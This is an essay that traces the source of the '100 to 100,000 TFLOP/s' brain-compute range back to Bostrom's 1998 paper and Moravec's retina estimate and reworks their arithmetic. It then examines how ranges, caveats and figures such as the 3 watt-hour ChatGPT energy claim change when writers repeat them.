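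Searches for "100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s" have found no page that gives the range in those words, which leaves no citation to follow. Someone may still have used that wording, since search engines miss much of what is in books, slides and deleted pages.

A range of 0.1 to 100 petaFLOP/s is the same as 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Older sources often use "ops" (operations per second of an unspecified kind) or MIPS (millions of instructions per second). If one instruction counts as one operation, the range is 100 million to 100 billion MIPS. Text copied from a web page often loses its superscripts, so a search for "1014 and 1017 ops" can succeed where the correct notation fails.

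Searching for the powers of ten leads to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, in which Bostrom (1998) concluded that human-level intelligence "probably requires between 10^14 and 10^17 ops". Both endpoints and the subject match the running example. Bostrom, a philosopher, was giving reasons to expect machines much smarter than people within the first third of this century.

That makes the paper a strong candidate for the source, but two people can arrive at the same round numbers independently. Suppose forecasters choose a whole power of ten from 10^12 to 10^16 as the lower bound and set the upper bound one to five orders of magnitude higher. Only 25 ranges are possible, so some forecasters will agree by chance. The three invented factors used earlier to show how ranges multiply also gave 10^14 to 10^17.

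Several other ranges nearly fit. For example, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle put the brain's raw computing power at 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, also a thousandfold range, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), published nine years before Bostrom's paper.

| Source | Range | Against 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 10^14 to 10^17 ops | Same endpoints, different unit |
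| Merkle | 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second | Same width, both ends ten times lower |
| Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | Same top, bottom ten times lower |
| AI Impacts | 9,000 to 337,000 TFLOP/s | Same unit, neither endpoint |

A citation would show where a page got its range, and so would unusual details copied from the source. Bostrom's paper contains several, including an assumption of five bits per nerve signal and a pair of dates for reaching each end of the range. A page that repeated these details along with the endpoints would almost certainly have taken them from his paper, but the range alone contains nothing that identifies its source.

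### Reworking the top

Bostrom gets the top by multiplying four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

He gives the result as 10^17 ops. Rounding to a power of ten removes a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. He cites no source for any of the four numbers, and he introduces the last as "say, 5 bits", so it is evidently a guess.

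He also switches from bits to operations without explanation. A bit measures information and an operation is a step of work, so no fixed rate converts one into the other. A single addition of two 16-bit numbers takes in 32 bits, so a computer could take in 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second with only about 8 × 10^15 additions. But working out what a signal does to the next neuron may take many operations. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which would give 5 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s for Bostrom's 5 × 10^16 signals a second. Bostrom's figure amounts to five operations per signal. That is within Carlsmith's range, so the figure may be reasonable even though counting bits doesn't justify it.

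Restating the top of the range as 100,000 TFLOP/s also converts operations of no particular kind to floating-point operations. Bostrom seems relaxed about this, since he converts a speed from flops to ops without comment in a later postscript.

He treats the top of the range as close to an upper bound because the calculation assumes that no signal is redundant, while he says large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. In a note, he gives one reason the figure could be higher. Whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and a simulation that tracked time in steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10 would need ten times as many operations. He doesn't raise the estimate because he thinks his other inputs are too high. He may be right, but he doesn't calculate whether the errors are of similar size.

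### Reworking the bottom

For the bottom, Bostrom relies on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whom he cites as "Moravec 1997". A passage that he quotes under that reference appears in an online preview of a chapter from Moravec's book. There, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, compares edge and motion detectors in the retina with similar computer-vision programs and concludes that the retina does the work of 1,000 MIPS. He takes the brain to be worth 100,000 times as much. The full derivation is in a journal article, where Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the comparison in four steps:

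1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per image.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

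The last step contributes most to the answer and has the least support. Moravec gives the brain's volume as 1,500 cubic centimetres and describes the retina as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick. By these dimensions, the brain is more than 30,000 times as large as the retina, which is consistent with a factor of 100,000 but doesn't establish it.

Bostrom describes the calculation differently, as multiplying the processing capacity of an average neuron in the region by the number of neurons in the brain. Moravec counts 10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^11 in the brain, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000. The result would be 10^12 instructions per second, one hundredth of the figure Bostrom reports, and his range would span five orders of magnitude instead of three.

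Merkle scaled from the retina to the brain by number of nerve cells. He gave the retina 10^10 additions a second, ten times Moravec's figure, because he assumed that each computation happens 100 times a second rather than ten. He multiplied by 100 to 10,000 and got 10^12 to 10^14 for the brain. Carlsmith's multipliers would put Moravec's estimate anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15. The bottom of Bostrom's range is therefore one value from a range that itself spans a factor of 1,000.

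Moravec uses the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess it was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, yet Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov can apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concludes that the match supports his estimate. But he has no separate measurement of that efficiency. If his brain estimate had been ten times higher, he could have assumed an efficiency of one three-hundredth, and readers would have had little basis for objecting.

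Moravec's figure also needs converting from MIPS to FLOP/s. Grace (2015) uses a conversion from Sandberg and Bostrom in which 2.3 MIPS correspond to about one million FLOP/s. At that rate, Moravec's 100 million MIPS become 43 TFLOP/s, so the bottom of the range, carefully converted, would be less than half the 100 TFLOP/s in the running example.

### A range of optimisation

The top of the range assumes a program that simulates every neuron individually, while the bottom assumes one that replaces groups of about a thousand neurons with code that does the same job with much less computation. Moravec says that his figure, which comes to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, is probably too low to simulate a real neuron. He meant it for very efficient programs that reproduce the overall behaviour of such groups.

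Bostrom introduces his range with the phrase "Depending on degree of optimization assumed". Its endpoints come from different assumptions, but the values between them also make sense. For example, a program that needed one-thirtieth of the computation required to simulate every neuron would need about 3 × 10^15 ops. Values between the three levels of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's later work don't make sense in this way.

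The bottom of the range is reachable only if a program can save as much computation on the cortex as on the retina. Bostrom sees no reason to expect less. Evolution has presumably already made a simple task like edge detection efficient, and there may be even more waste in the regions responsible for higher thought. He admits that too little was known at the time about the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to write such a program. Carlsmith is more cautious about extrapolating from the retina, partly because the rest of the brain may differ from it. Their disagreement matters because it is about whether the estimate can be brought down from the top of the range to the bottom, and knowing the speed of a neuron wouldn't resolve it.

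The derivation doesn't give the probability that the true value falls within the range. The only hint is the word "probably", which could mean 55% or 95%. Bostrom is also firmer about the upper end than the lower. He says the true value can't be much above the top, but thinks very advanced optimisation could quite possibly take it below 10^14, although he expects the "entrance level" to be about there. A log-normal distribution fitted to these endpoints would be symmetric on a log scale, which he seems to reject.

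### The earlier version

An earlier text of the paper, which Bostrom (1997) labelled version 1.1 and dated 10 December, survives on another person's website. It has the same inputs, endpoints and dates as the later one, but the sentence that gives the range is worded differently.

| | December 1997 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Simulating the processing of a human brain | Human-level intelligence |
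| Range | 10^14 to 10^17 ops | 10^14 to 10^17 ops |
| Confidence | Not "100% sure that the value is within this interval" | "Probably" |

Changing the quantity makes the claim much broader. Counting neurons and synapses is a way to estimate the computing power needed to simulate a brain. For a machine that doesn't simulate one, the count shows at most how much computing power would be enough. The revised paper changes the conclusion but not the derivation, which still refers to simulating the brain where it calculates the two ends of the range.

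The running example is about human-level AI, so it matches the revised wording better than the original. If it derives from Bostrom, it probably comes from the later text, and someone removed the word "probably" from the claim.

Bostrom's later summary in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* is more careful about the two estimates. He gives about 10^14 operations per second, which he credits to Moravec, and about 10^16 to 10^17 based on the number of synapses and their firing rate. The two ends of the range therefore come from rival methods, and Bostrom accepts that the synapse-based method behind the top end could also give a value ten times lower.

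### Checking the neuron count

Bostrom and Moravec both say the brain has 100 billion neurons without citing a source, but the figure was less settled than they make it look. Merkle, citing a neuroscience textbook, had given a hundredfold range, 10^10 to 10^12 nerve cells, with 100 billion at its logarithmic middle. Christopher von Bartheld and colleagues reviewed the history of counting brain cells and found that the 100 billion figure was widely used but poorly sourced.

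Frederico Azevedo and colleagues later counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. They broke brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples and scaled up. The uniform suspension matters because neurons are packed much more densely in some brain regions than in others.

Replacing 100 billion neurons with 86 billion lowers the top of the range from 2.5 × 10^17 to 2.2 × 10^17, a change of 0.07 orders of magnitude. Bostrom's rounding made six times as much difference on a logarithmic scale. Even this small correction assumes that the number of synapses per neuron stays at 5,000. The calculation depends on the total number of synapses, and if that total comes from a separate measurement, a new neuron count doesn't change it. Bostrom's total is 5 × 10^14. Using Moravec's total of 10^14 would divide the top by five, and using Merkle's 10^15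 would double it.

The neuron count is therefore a good example of an input that is wrong, famous and nearly irrelevant.

### Checking the firing rate

The firing rate matters far more. Bostrom's 100 signals a second is an average over every synapse in the brain. Neurons can fire that fast, and Moravec mentions 1,000 pulses a second, but a neuron's maximum rate is weak evidence of its average. With 5 × 10^14 synapses, Bostrom's rate implies 5 × 10^16 synaptic signals a second.

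Merkle assumed about 10 impulses a second. He also calculated a limit from the brain's energy supply. A nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel one millimetre, so 10 watts of useful power can move impulses a combined 2 × 10^15 millimetres each second. He guessed that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre, which makes the limit 2 × 10^15 synaptic signals a second. On the same assumptions, Bostrom's rate would require 250 watts, ten times Merkle's figure for the brain's total consumption.

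Merkle's guess of one synapse per millimetre is the weak point. He reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, long enough for at most 100 synapses in a row, while the signal travels about 100 millimetres. But this counts only the synapses along a single path. If a nerve fibre makes many contacts along each millimetre, one impulse can deliver many signals for little extra energy spent on travel. At 25 contacts per millimetre, Bostrom's rate would fit within the 10 watts.

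Later estimates are lower still, including Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 spikes pass through synapses each second. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* revises Carlsmith's figure down to 10^13 to 10^14. The table keeps Bostrom's five operations per signal and changes only the number of signals.

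| Basis | Synaptic signals per second | Top of the range, ops | Orders below 2.5 × 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 100 Hz | 5 × 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 0 |
| The same with 86 billion neurons | 4.3 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^17 | 0.07 |
| Merkle, 10 Hz and 10^15 synapses | 10^16 | 5 × 10^16 | 0.7 |
| Merkle, energy limit | 2 × 10^15 | 10^16 | 1.4 |
| Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 Hz with 86 billion neurons | 4.3 × 10^13 to 4.3 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^14 to 2.2 × 10^15 | 2.1 to 3.1 |
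| AI Impacts | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^13 to 3.2 × 10^15 | 1.9 to 3.4 |
| *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* | 10^13 to 10^14 | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^14 | 2.7 to 3.7 |

The last three rows shouldn't count as three independent estimates. The LessWrong post starts from Carlsmith's number, and Carlsmith thanks AI Impacts for sharing unpublished research on comparing brains with computers. Still, in all three, the top of the range is roughly two to four orders of magnitude below Bostrom's.

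Moravec's estimate doesn't use a firing rate, so the bottom of the range doesn't change. At Carlsmith's lowest rate, the corrected top of the range is only about twice Moravec's estimate, and some of the other corrected values fall below that estimate. Most of the thousandfold gap that Bostrom attributed to optimisation could therefore be due to a firing rate that was too high.

One defense of the 100 comes from a note in which Bostrom says it corresponds to a simulation that tracks time in steps of 10 milliseconds. A program that updates every synapse at each step does so 100 times a second whether or not any neuron fires, so a lower firing rate doesn't reduce the computation, and the top of the range stays near 2 × 10^17. To benefit from quiet neurons, a program has to skip inactive synapses, which current chips do badly. A reply to the LessWrong post accepts 10^14 spikes through synapses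 a second as the better middle estimate, but objects that graphics chips reach their rated speeds only on dense matrix multiplication, whereas spikes are sparse. However, the main text of Bostrom's paper presents the 100 as a fact about the brain, and the brain's actual firing rate is almost certainly lower.

### Dates for each end

Bostrom used the range to predict when computers would be fast enough. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, and assumed speeds would double every 12 or 18 months.

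| End of the range | Doublings needed | Date by this arithmetic | Bostrom's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | Early 2004 or early 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | About the start of 2014 or 2022 | |
| 2.5 × 10^17 ops | 17.3 | 2015 or about the start of 2024 | 2015 or 2024 |

His dates for the top of his range fit the unrounded figure, not the 10^17 he prints. The difference is only one or two years, but redoing the arithmetic is worthwhile because a reader who pairs the printed top with the printed dates is using two different numbers.

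A larger problem is that Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012, and both dates for the top of the range are later than that. He expected hardware for human-level AI to exist within the first quarter of the century, and leading AI laboratories to have it within another ten years, or sooner if funders took the prospect seriously.

Supercomputers did reach these speeds roughly on schedule. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reports that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops, more than twice the bottom of his range. In an earlier postscript, from August 2000, he expected IBM's Blue Gene project to pass 10^15 ops around 2005, which was too hopeful. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, the Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above the top of Bostrom's range even before that figure was rounded. These results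 support the hardware forecast, but they don't test whether 10^14 or 10^17 ops is the right requirement.

### The postscripts

The 2005 postscript also contains a number well outside the range. The Blue Brain project, which IBM and a Swiss institute had just launched, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 flops. Bostrom says simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, two orders of magnitude above his own figure for simulating neurons.

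The arithmetic doesn't fit his neuron count. The project's computer would perform 2.3 × 10^9 operations a second for each neuron. Multiplying that by 10^11 neurons gives 2.3 × 10^20, ten times his figure, whereas 10^10 neurons would give his answer. He may have meant only part of the brain, or he may have dropped a factor of ten.

In either case, Bostrom doesn't extend his range to include the new number, for good reason. A neuroscientist can use any amount of computing power to simulate a cell in detail, so a detailed simulation is weak evidence of how much is needed for thought. He says that if the project succeeded, it would give hard evidence of an upper bound. The same postscript reports that reproducing the early stages of hearing had led to another estimate of 10^14 for the whole brain, in agreement with Moravec. A reader who took only the 2 × 10^19 from the postscript would think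 Bostrom had raised his estimate, and would miss the new support he reported for the bottom of his range.

The last postscript, from March 2008, contains the only numerical probability that Bostrom attaches to his own forecast. He explains that in outlining "the case for" superintelligence within the first third of the century, he hadn't meant to deny that there was a case against it. All things considered, he gave less than a 50% probability to its arrival by 2033. This probability is for a date and depends on software and much else as well as hardware, so it doesn't tell us how likely the range is to contain the true value. But it does rule out the common assumption that Bostrom must have thought his conclusion likely because he argued for it.

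### Where the trail ends

The top of the range can be traced back only to December 1997, when Bostrom gave four factors without citations. He may have taken them from a textbook, but he doesn't name one, and further searching would be guesswork.

The low end of the range can be traced back further. Merkle cites Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* for the method of scaling up from the retina, so the method is at least ten years older than the revised paper. The figure of 100 instructions per detection is based on programs for robot vision, a field in which Moravec had worked. The figure of 100,000 for the size of the brain relative to the retina is based on his rough dimensions.

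A useful record of the search grades each link separately:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the TFLOP/s range to Bostrom's revised paper | Same endpoints and subject, no citation | Plausible but unproven |
| From the revised paper to the 1997 version | Same author, inputs and endpoints | Firm |
| From the top to its four factors | Bostrom states the calculation | Firm, but the factors have no source |
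| From the bottom to Moravec's retina estimate | Bostrom names Moravec and gives his result | Firm, although he misdescribes the scaling |
| From ops to FLOP/s | None | Made by an unknown person |

The first and last rows are still worth searching for, and a single document could settle both if it converted Bostrom's ops to TFLOP/s and cited him for the endpoints. Until someone finds one, "Bostrom's range" is the right name for 10^14 to 10^17 ops but only probably right for 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s.

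## How ranges change when they are repeated

If the running example comes from Bostrom, somebody converted his estimate from ops to TFLOP/s and dropped his "probably". No known document shows where that happened. For several other estimates, both the original and the repetition survive. In most of these cases, the repetition keeps the correct digits but changes the words around them.

### A distribution that Bostrom never gave

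The Uncertain Future, a web application Rayhawk and colleagues presented in 2009, required users to enter a probability distribution for every unknown in its model. Few people know enough to supply them all, so the designers put experts' views beside each question. A user who knew little about nuclear risk, for example, could defer to the experts on it and use her own judgement on other questions.

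One question is how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain, "perhaps at an abstract level". The question's help file includes the views of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, each with a button that loads a distribution into the model. Bostrom's button enters a mean of 19.3 and a standard deviation of 3.

The help file gives no units for these numbers, but they are almost certainly powers of ten, because the file quotes the figure of 2 × 10^19 ops from Bostrom's 2005 postscript, and the base-10 logarithm of that figure is 19.3. The 90% range is then 10^(19.3 ± 1.645 × 3), or about 10^14.4 to 10^24.2, which spans nearly ten orders of magnitude.

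Bostrom gave no such range. His figure of 2 × 10^19 was for simulating a whole brain at the level of detail the Blue Brain project planned, which is far more than an abstract simulation would need. The main text of the same paper gives his own range, 10^14 to 10^17 ops, which doesn't appear in the help file. He gave no standard deviation for either figure.

| | Author's range | Loaded mean and standard deviation | 90% range this implies | Probability it gives the author's range |
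|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 10^14 to 10^17 | 19.3 and 3 | 10^14.4 to 10^24.2 | 18% |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 to 10^15 | 14.5 and 1 | 10^12.9 to 10^16.1 | 38% |

The loaded distribution gives a 78% chance that the requirement is above 10^17, although Bostrom thought it couldn't be much higher than that. The buttons also create a disagreement between the two experts by placing their centres almost five orders of magnitude apart, even though Kurzweil's range lies entirely inside Bostrom's.

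The designers have a reasonable defence. Their model couldn't run on a bare range, and they had themselves complained that Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his. When a user loads an expert's distribution, the application displays a message calling it "our interpretation", and she can adjust the curve. But the numbers can be quoted without the message. Someone who wrote that "Bostrom's 90% range is 10^14.4 to 10^24.2" would be wrongly attributing the application's range to Bostrom.

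A reader can catch this kind of error by searching the cited document for the percentage, mean or standard deviation attributed to it. Bostrom's paper has none of these for the computing power of the brain.

### Two probabilities that became a range

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that AI able to do nearly all human work at the price of human labour is a long way off. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Coefficient Giving, the funder that had published Carlsmith's report. In their summary of the report, its four methods "converge on a broad range" of about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s for the computation occurring in the human brain.

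Both endpoints are in the report, but Carlsmith didn't offer them as the ends of a range.

| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| The bottom is 10^15 | 10^15 is more likely than not enough |
| The top is 10^21 | There is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required |
| The four methods converge | The methods give figures from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21, and two ranges based on the retina don't overlap |
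| The computation occurs in the brain | The speed would be enough to match the brain's performance |

The most serious change is to the bottom of the range. Carlsmith gives less than a 50% chance that the minimum is above 10^15, so the range of 10^15 to 10^21 leaves out more than half of his probability. A reader who took it for a 90% range would greatly overestimate how much it covers.

The change in what is being estimated is less obvious. Carlsmith says that his estimates don't assume the brain performs anything like FLOPs. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he extends his bridge comparison by likening a request for the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. That question has no answer until someone says what the comparison is for.

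Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They add about three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complicated than simple models of them, and about two because a neuron also computes when it does not fire. Their result is three to four orders of magnitude above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and he had already considered both of their reasons for a higher figure without being persuaded. They may be right, but they describe the result as within the upper end of Carlsmith's range, which makes it sound compatible with his findings.

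"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" assumes that an NVIDIA H100 chip delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour, so its figure for the brain implies a cost of $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. With Carlsmith's 10^15, the cost would be $2.50 an hour, already below the paper's threshold of $25. The paper gives costs a 16% chance of falling below that threshold by 2043, and multiplies this by nine other probabilities to get 0.4%. If the 16% were 100%, the result would be 2.5%. The conclusion that transformative AGI is unlikely by 2043 therefore doesn't depend on the misreport, though the exact probability depends partly on the brain estimate.

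They treat Cotra's training estimates similarly, giving her range as 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP and attributing its width to the difference between one human lifetime and the lives of all animals in history. But her evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, so that difference can't explain the top nine orders of magnitude, which fall in a part of her distribution that isn't set by any anchor.

A reader can find such errors by looking up each endpoint in the source and copying out the verb used with it. If one endpoint "is enough" and the other "is required", they can't form a single range without further argument.

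### One estimate counted twice

The same essay reviews estimates by Cotra, Carlsmith and the chip company Cerebras, and calls their approaches "somewhat convergent". Cotra and Carlsmith agree on 10^15 FLOP/s as a central figure for the brain. But Carlsmith thanked Cotra for comments on his report and wrote that her investigation "draws on my analysis", so she would have arrived at about the same number whether or not his was right.

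Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present Cotra's figure as her own calculation, based on 10^15 synapses that each fire about once a second, with one FLOP per firing. Those inputs also fall within Carlsmith's ranges, so the calculation doesn't make her figure independent evidence. The Cerebras estimate is only partly independent. The company defined a human-scale model as one with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, so its estimate doesn't need a firing rate but still depends on the synapse count.

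To calculate the effect of this mistake, suppose two forecasters each give a 90% range three orders of magnitude wide, and a reader averages their estimates on a logarithmic scale. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the 90% range for the average is 3 × √((1 + ρ)/2) orders of magnitude wide.

| Relation between the errors | Width of the 90% range for the average |
|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 2.1 orders |
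| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 2.6 orders |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 3 orders |

If the second forecaster took her number from the first, her estimate adds no evidence, and the reader should leave the range at three orders of magnitude. Treating the two estimates as independent would narrow the range by almost 30%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't narrow it, because they think both estimates are too low. But when they fault both forecasters for counting only the moments at which neurons fire, they are criticising a single assumption, and the criticism doesn't depend on how many people made it.

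Acknowledgements and footnotes are the best places to look for links between two estimates. If correcting a mistake in one of the first estimate's inputs would require changing the second, the two aren't independent.

### A caveat that stayed behind

A range can lose its caveat when the two appear in different parts of the source. AI Impacts gives its range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s in the opening sentence of its page. Its warning that it hasn't reviewed the older estimates is further down, beside a table of them reproduced from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, so anyone who copies only the opening sentence omits the warning.

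The LessWrong post that calls nearly the same span the "academic consensus" may have lost the warning in this way, or the post may have used another source. AI Impacts' page also lists 19 incoming links, including one from a list titled "25 Kickass Random Facts". The link doesn't show whether that list kept a caveat about unreviewed estimates, but it seems unlikely that a list of random facts would include one.

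Labels can go missing in the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom marked their three figures "emulation only". AI Impacts keeps that label in a note, but its opening sentence describes all the estimates as the computing power needed to replicate the brain's "relevant activities". Sandberg and Bostrom expected a $1 million supercomputer to reach the least detailed of the three levels, 10^18 FLOP/s, in 2019 and the most detailed, 10^25, in 2044. A reader who sees only "10^18 to 10^25" may think hardware progress is uncertain by 25 years, when the gap comes from the choice of how much detail to simulate.

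A caveat can also survive repetition. When Carlsmith repeated AI Impacts' conversion from message-passing speed, he lost a little precision by rounding the endpoints to 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he told readers that he hadn't vetted the estimate. Readers can check whether another repetition has kept such a caveat by reading the paragraphs around the range in the original, including the notes, and looking for any sentence in which the author declines to endorse it.

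### A remark that became a measurement

According to a popular claim, a ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. The claim gives a single number rather than a range, but its history is unusually well documented. It goes back to de Vries (2023), who reached the number in two ways in the commentary *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*.

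De Vries' simpler estimate starts from a February 2023 Reuters report, which quoted Alphabet's chairman as saying that an exchange with a language model could "likely cost 10 times more" than a keyword search. De Vries multiplied 0.3 watt-hours, the figure Google published in 2009 for one search, by 10 and got 3 watt-hours. But the chairman was talking about cost, and electricity is only part of that, perhaps a small part. De Vries estimates that putting a ChatGPT-like system into every Google search would take servers worth about $100 billion, or $33 billion a year over three years, and 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2.9 billion a year, less than a tenth as much as the servers.

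The popular version then presents "ten times" as a finding about electricity, although the figure de Vries used in the calculation was a remark about cost.

De Vries's other method is better. It uses an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers and answered 195 million requests a day. At 6.5 kilowatts each, the servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 watt-hours per request. De Vries wrote "at most" before the figure because the calculation assumes that every server draws full power around the clock. The figure is an upper limit if the firm's assumptions are correct, but nobody had measured ChatGPT's consumption.

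De Vries also gave higher figures. The servers needed to put AI into every Google search would use 6.9 to 8.9 watt-hours per request, and the open model BLOOM had a measured use of 3.96 watt-hours per request. People who repeat only the 3 watt-hour figure leave out all but the lowest estimate. They also tend to call the source a study, although de Vries' university lists it under "Comment / Letter to the editor".

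In 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* revisited the question and arrived at about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. It compares its assumptions with those behind the older figure:

| Assumption | SemiAnalysis, as used by de Vries | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Length of the answer | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
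| Length of the question | 4,000 tokens | Short enough to ignore |
| Chip | NVIDIA A100 | NVIDIA H100 |
| Power per chip | 800 watts, the maximum | 1,050 watts, 70% of the maximum |
| Energy per query | At most 2.9 watt-hours | About 0.3 watt-hours |

The 500-token answer Epoch assumes takes 2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter for each token. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed needs about one second for that, and one second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 watt-hours. Under the older assumptions, the answer alone would take seven times as much computation, and the long question would add more. Most of the tenfold difference therefore comes from assumptions about the model and how people use it. Epoch also points out that researchers ran BLOOM for few users and without batching requests, which makes it a poor stand-in for a commercial service.

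Epoch's figure of 0.3 watt-hours is also an estimate, and most people who quote it will probably give only the number, without its conditions. With other assumptions about the model and the hardware, Epoch gets about 0.1 to 4 watt-hours. A question of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, raises the figure to around 2.5 watt-hours, and one of 100,000 tokens raises it to almost 40. The full span is about 400-fold, or 2.6 orders of magnitude.

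A similar figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query has circulated since. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, lists the missing details, including the model, the year and whether the figure covers cooling. Without them, the figure only weakly confirms Epoch's estimate of 0.3.

Products have also changed. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) gives a median of 3.91 watt-hours for reasoning queries that produce about 5,000 tokens, with the middle half between 2.15 and 7.05. The document answers an enquiry and is not the research behind the number, so it is better treated as a lead than as a source. If the figure is correct, "3 watt-hours" may be roughly right for a kind of query that ChatGPT didn't offer in 2023, but that would be a coincidence and wouldn't make the original calculation any better.

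Checking the units at every step would have exposed the problem with the simpler route, which started from a ratio of costs and produced a figure in watt-hours. The qualifiers attached to a number should be checked just as carefully. Here, "likely" and "at most" had both been dropped by the time the claim became popular.

### How often authors misreport their sources

Nobody seems to have measured how often people misquote technology forecasts. The best evidence comes from medicine, where *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared published claims with the sources cited for them. The review counts any claim attributed to a source as a quotation, even if it doesn't use the source's words.

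A major error means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, one article stated that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact immediate memory span and cited papers that never mention the syndrome. A minor error gets a detail wrong, as when "42 abscesses in 40 patients" becomes "42 patients". Many of the studies also count it as an error to cite a paper that only repeats the claim from another source. By that standard, citing AI Impacts for a figure from Sandberg and Bostrom's table would be an error even if the figure were copied correctly.

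Earlier reviews give different rates of inaccurate citation. The medical reviews are Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, and *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017). *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, reports a small study from ecology.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share in error |
|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | Quotations and references in 28 medical studies | 25.4% |
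| *Accuracy of cited “facts”* | Cited assertions in original research articles in medical journals | 14.5% |
| Baethge and Jergas | About 32,000 quotations in 46 medical studies | 16.9%, including 8.0% major |
| *MyCites* | 306 citations in ecology | 7.2% unsupported, and 11.1% open to another reading |

Quotation accuracy did not improve between 2015 and 2025, although the two papers by Jergas and Baethge seem to show that it did. Some of the studies had counted errors per reference, but an author may use one reference for several claims. The 2025 paper estimates the missing number of claims, at an average of 1.56 per reference, and divides the errors by that number. When Baethge and Jergas applied the same correction to the 28 older studies, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no trend over time. The 2017 review had already criticized earlier authors for reporting a ratio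 of errors to references as if it were a percentage of quotations.

The 95% confidence interval for the 16.9% figure is 14.1% to 20.0%, but this interval is for the average across studies. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could be expected to find anything from 5% to 46%. Studies that counted quotations directly averaged 21.5%, against 12.7% for those that needed the correction, so the true rate may well be above 17%.

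The error rate itself may have changed when it was repeated. Schneider quotes a speech by Holden Thorp, who serves with her on a US National Academies study of corrections and retractions, in which he said that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited paper. She links to Baethge and Jergas's review beside the quotation. If Thorp was referring to that review, he applied a result about medicine to all research and counted slips such as the 42 patients as misrepresentations. But Schneider also mentions other recent work on the subject, and the matching number does not prove that his figure came from the review, just as a match did not prove where Bostrom's endpoints came from.

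Even careful writers make small errors. Epoch AI's article on ChatGPT gives the average length of a chatbot's answer as 261 tokens in the main text and 269 in the appendix, and credits both figures to the same paper. The discrepancy doesn't affect Epoch's calculation, which uses 500 tokens.

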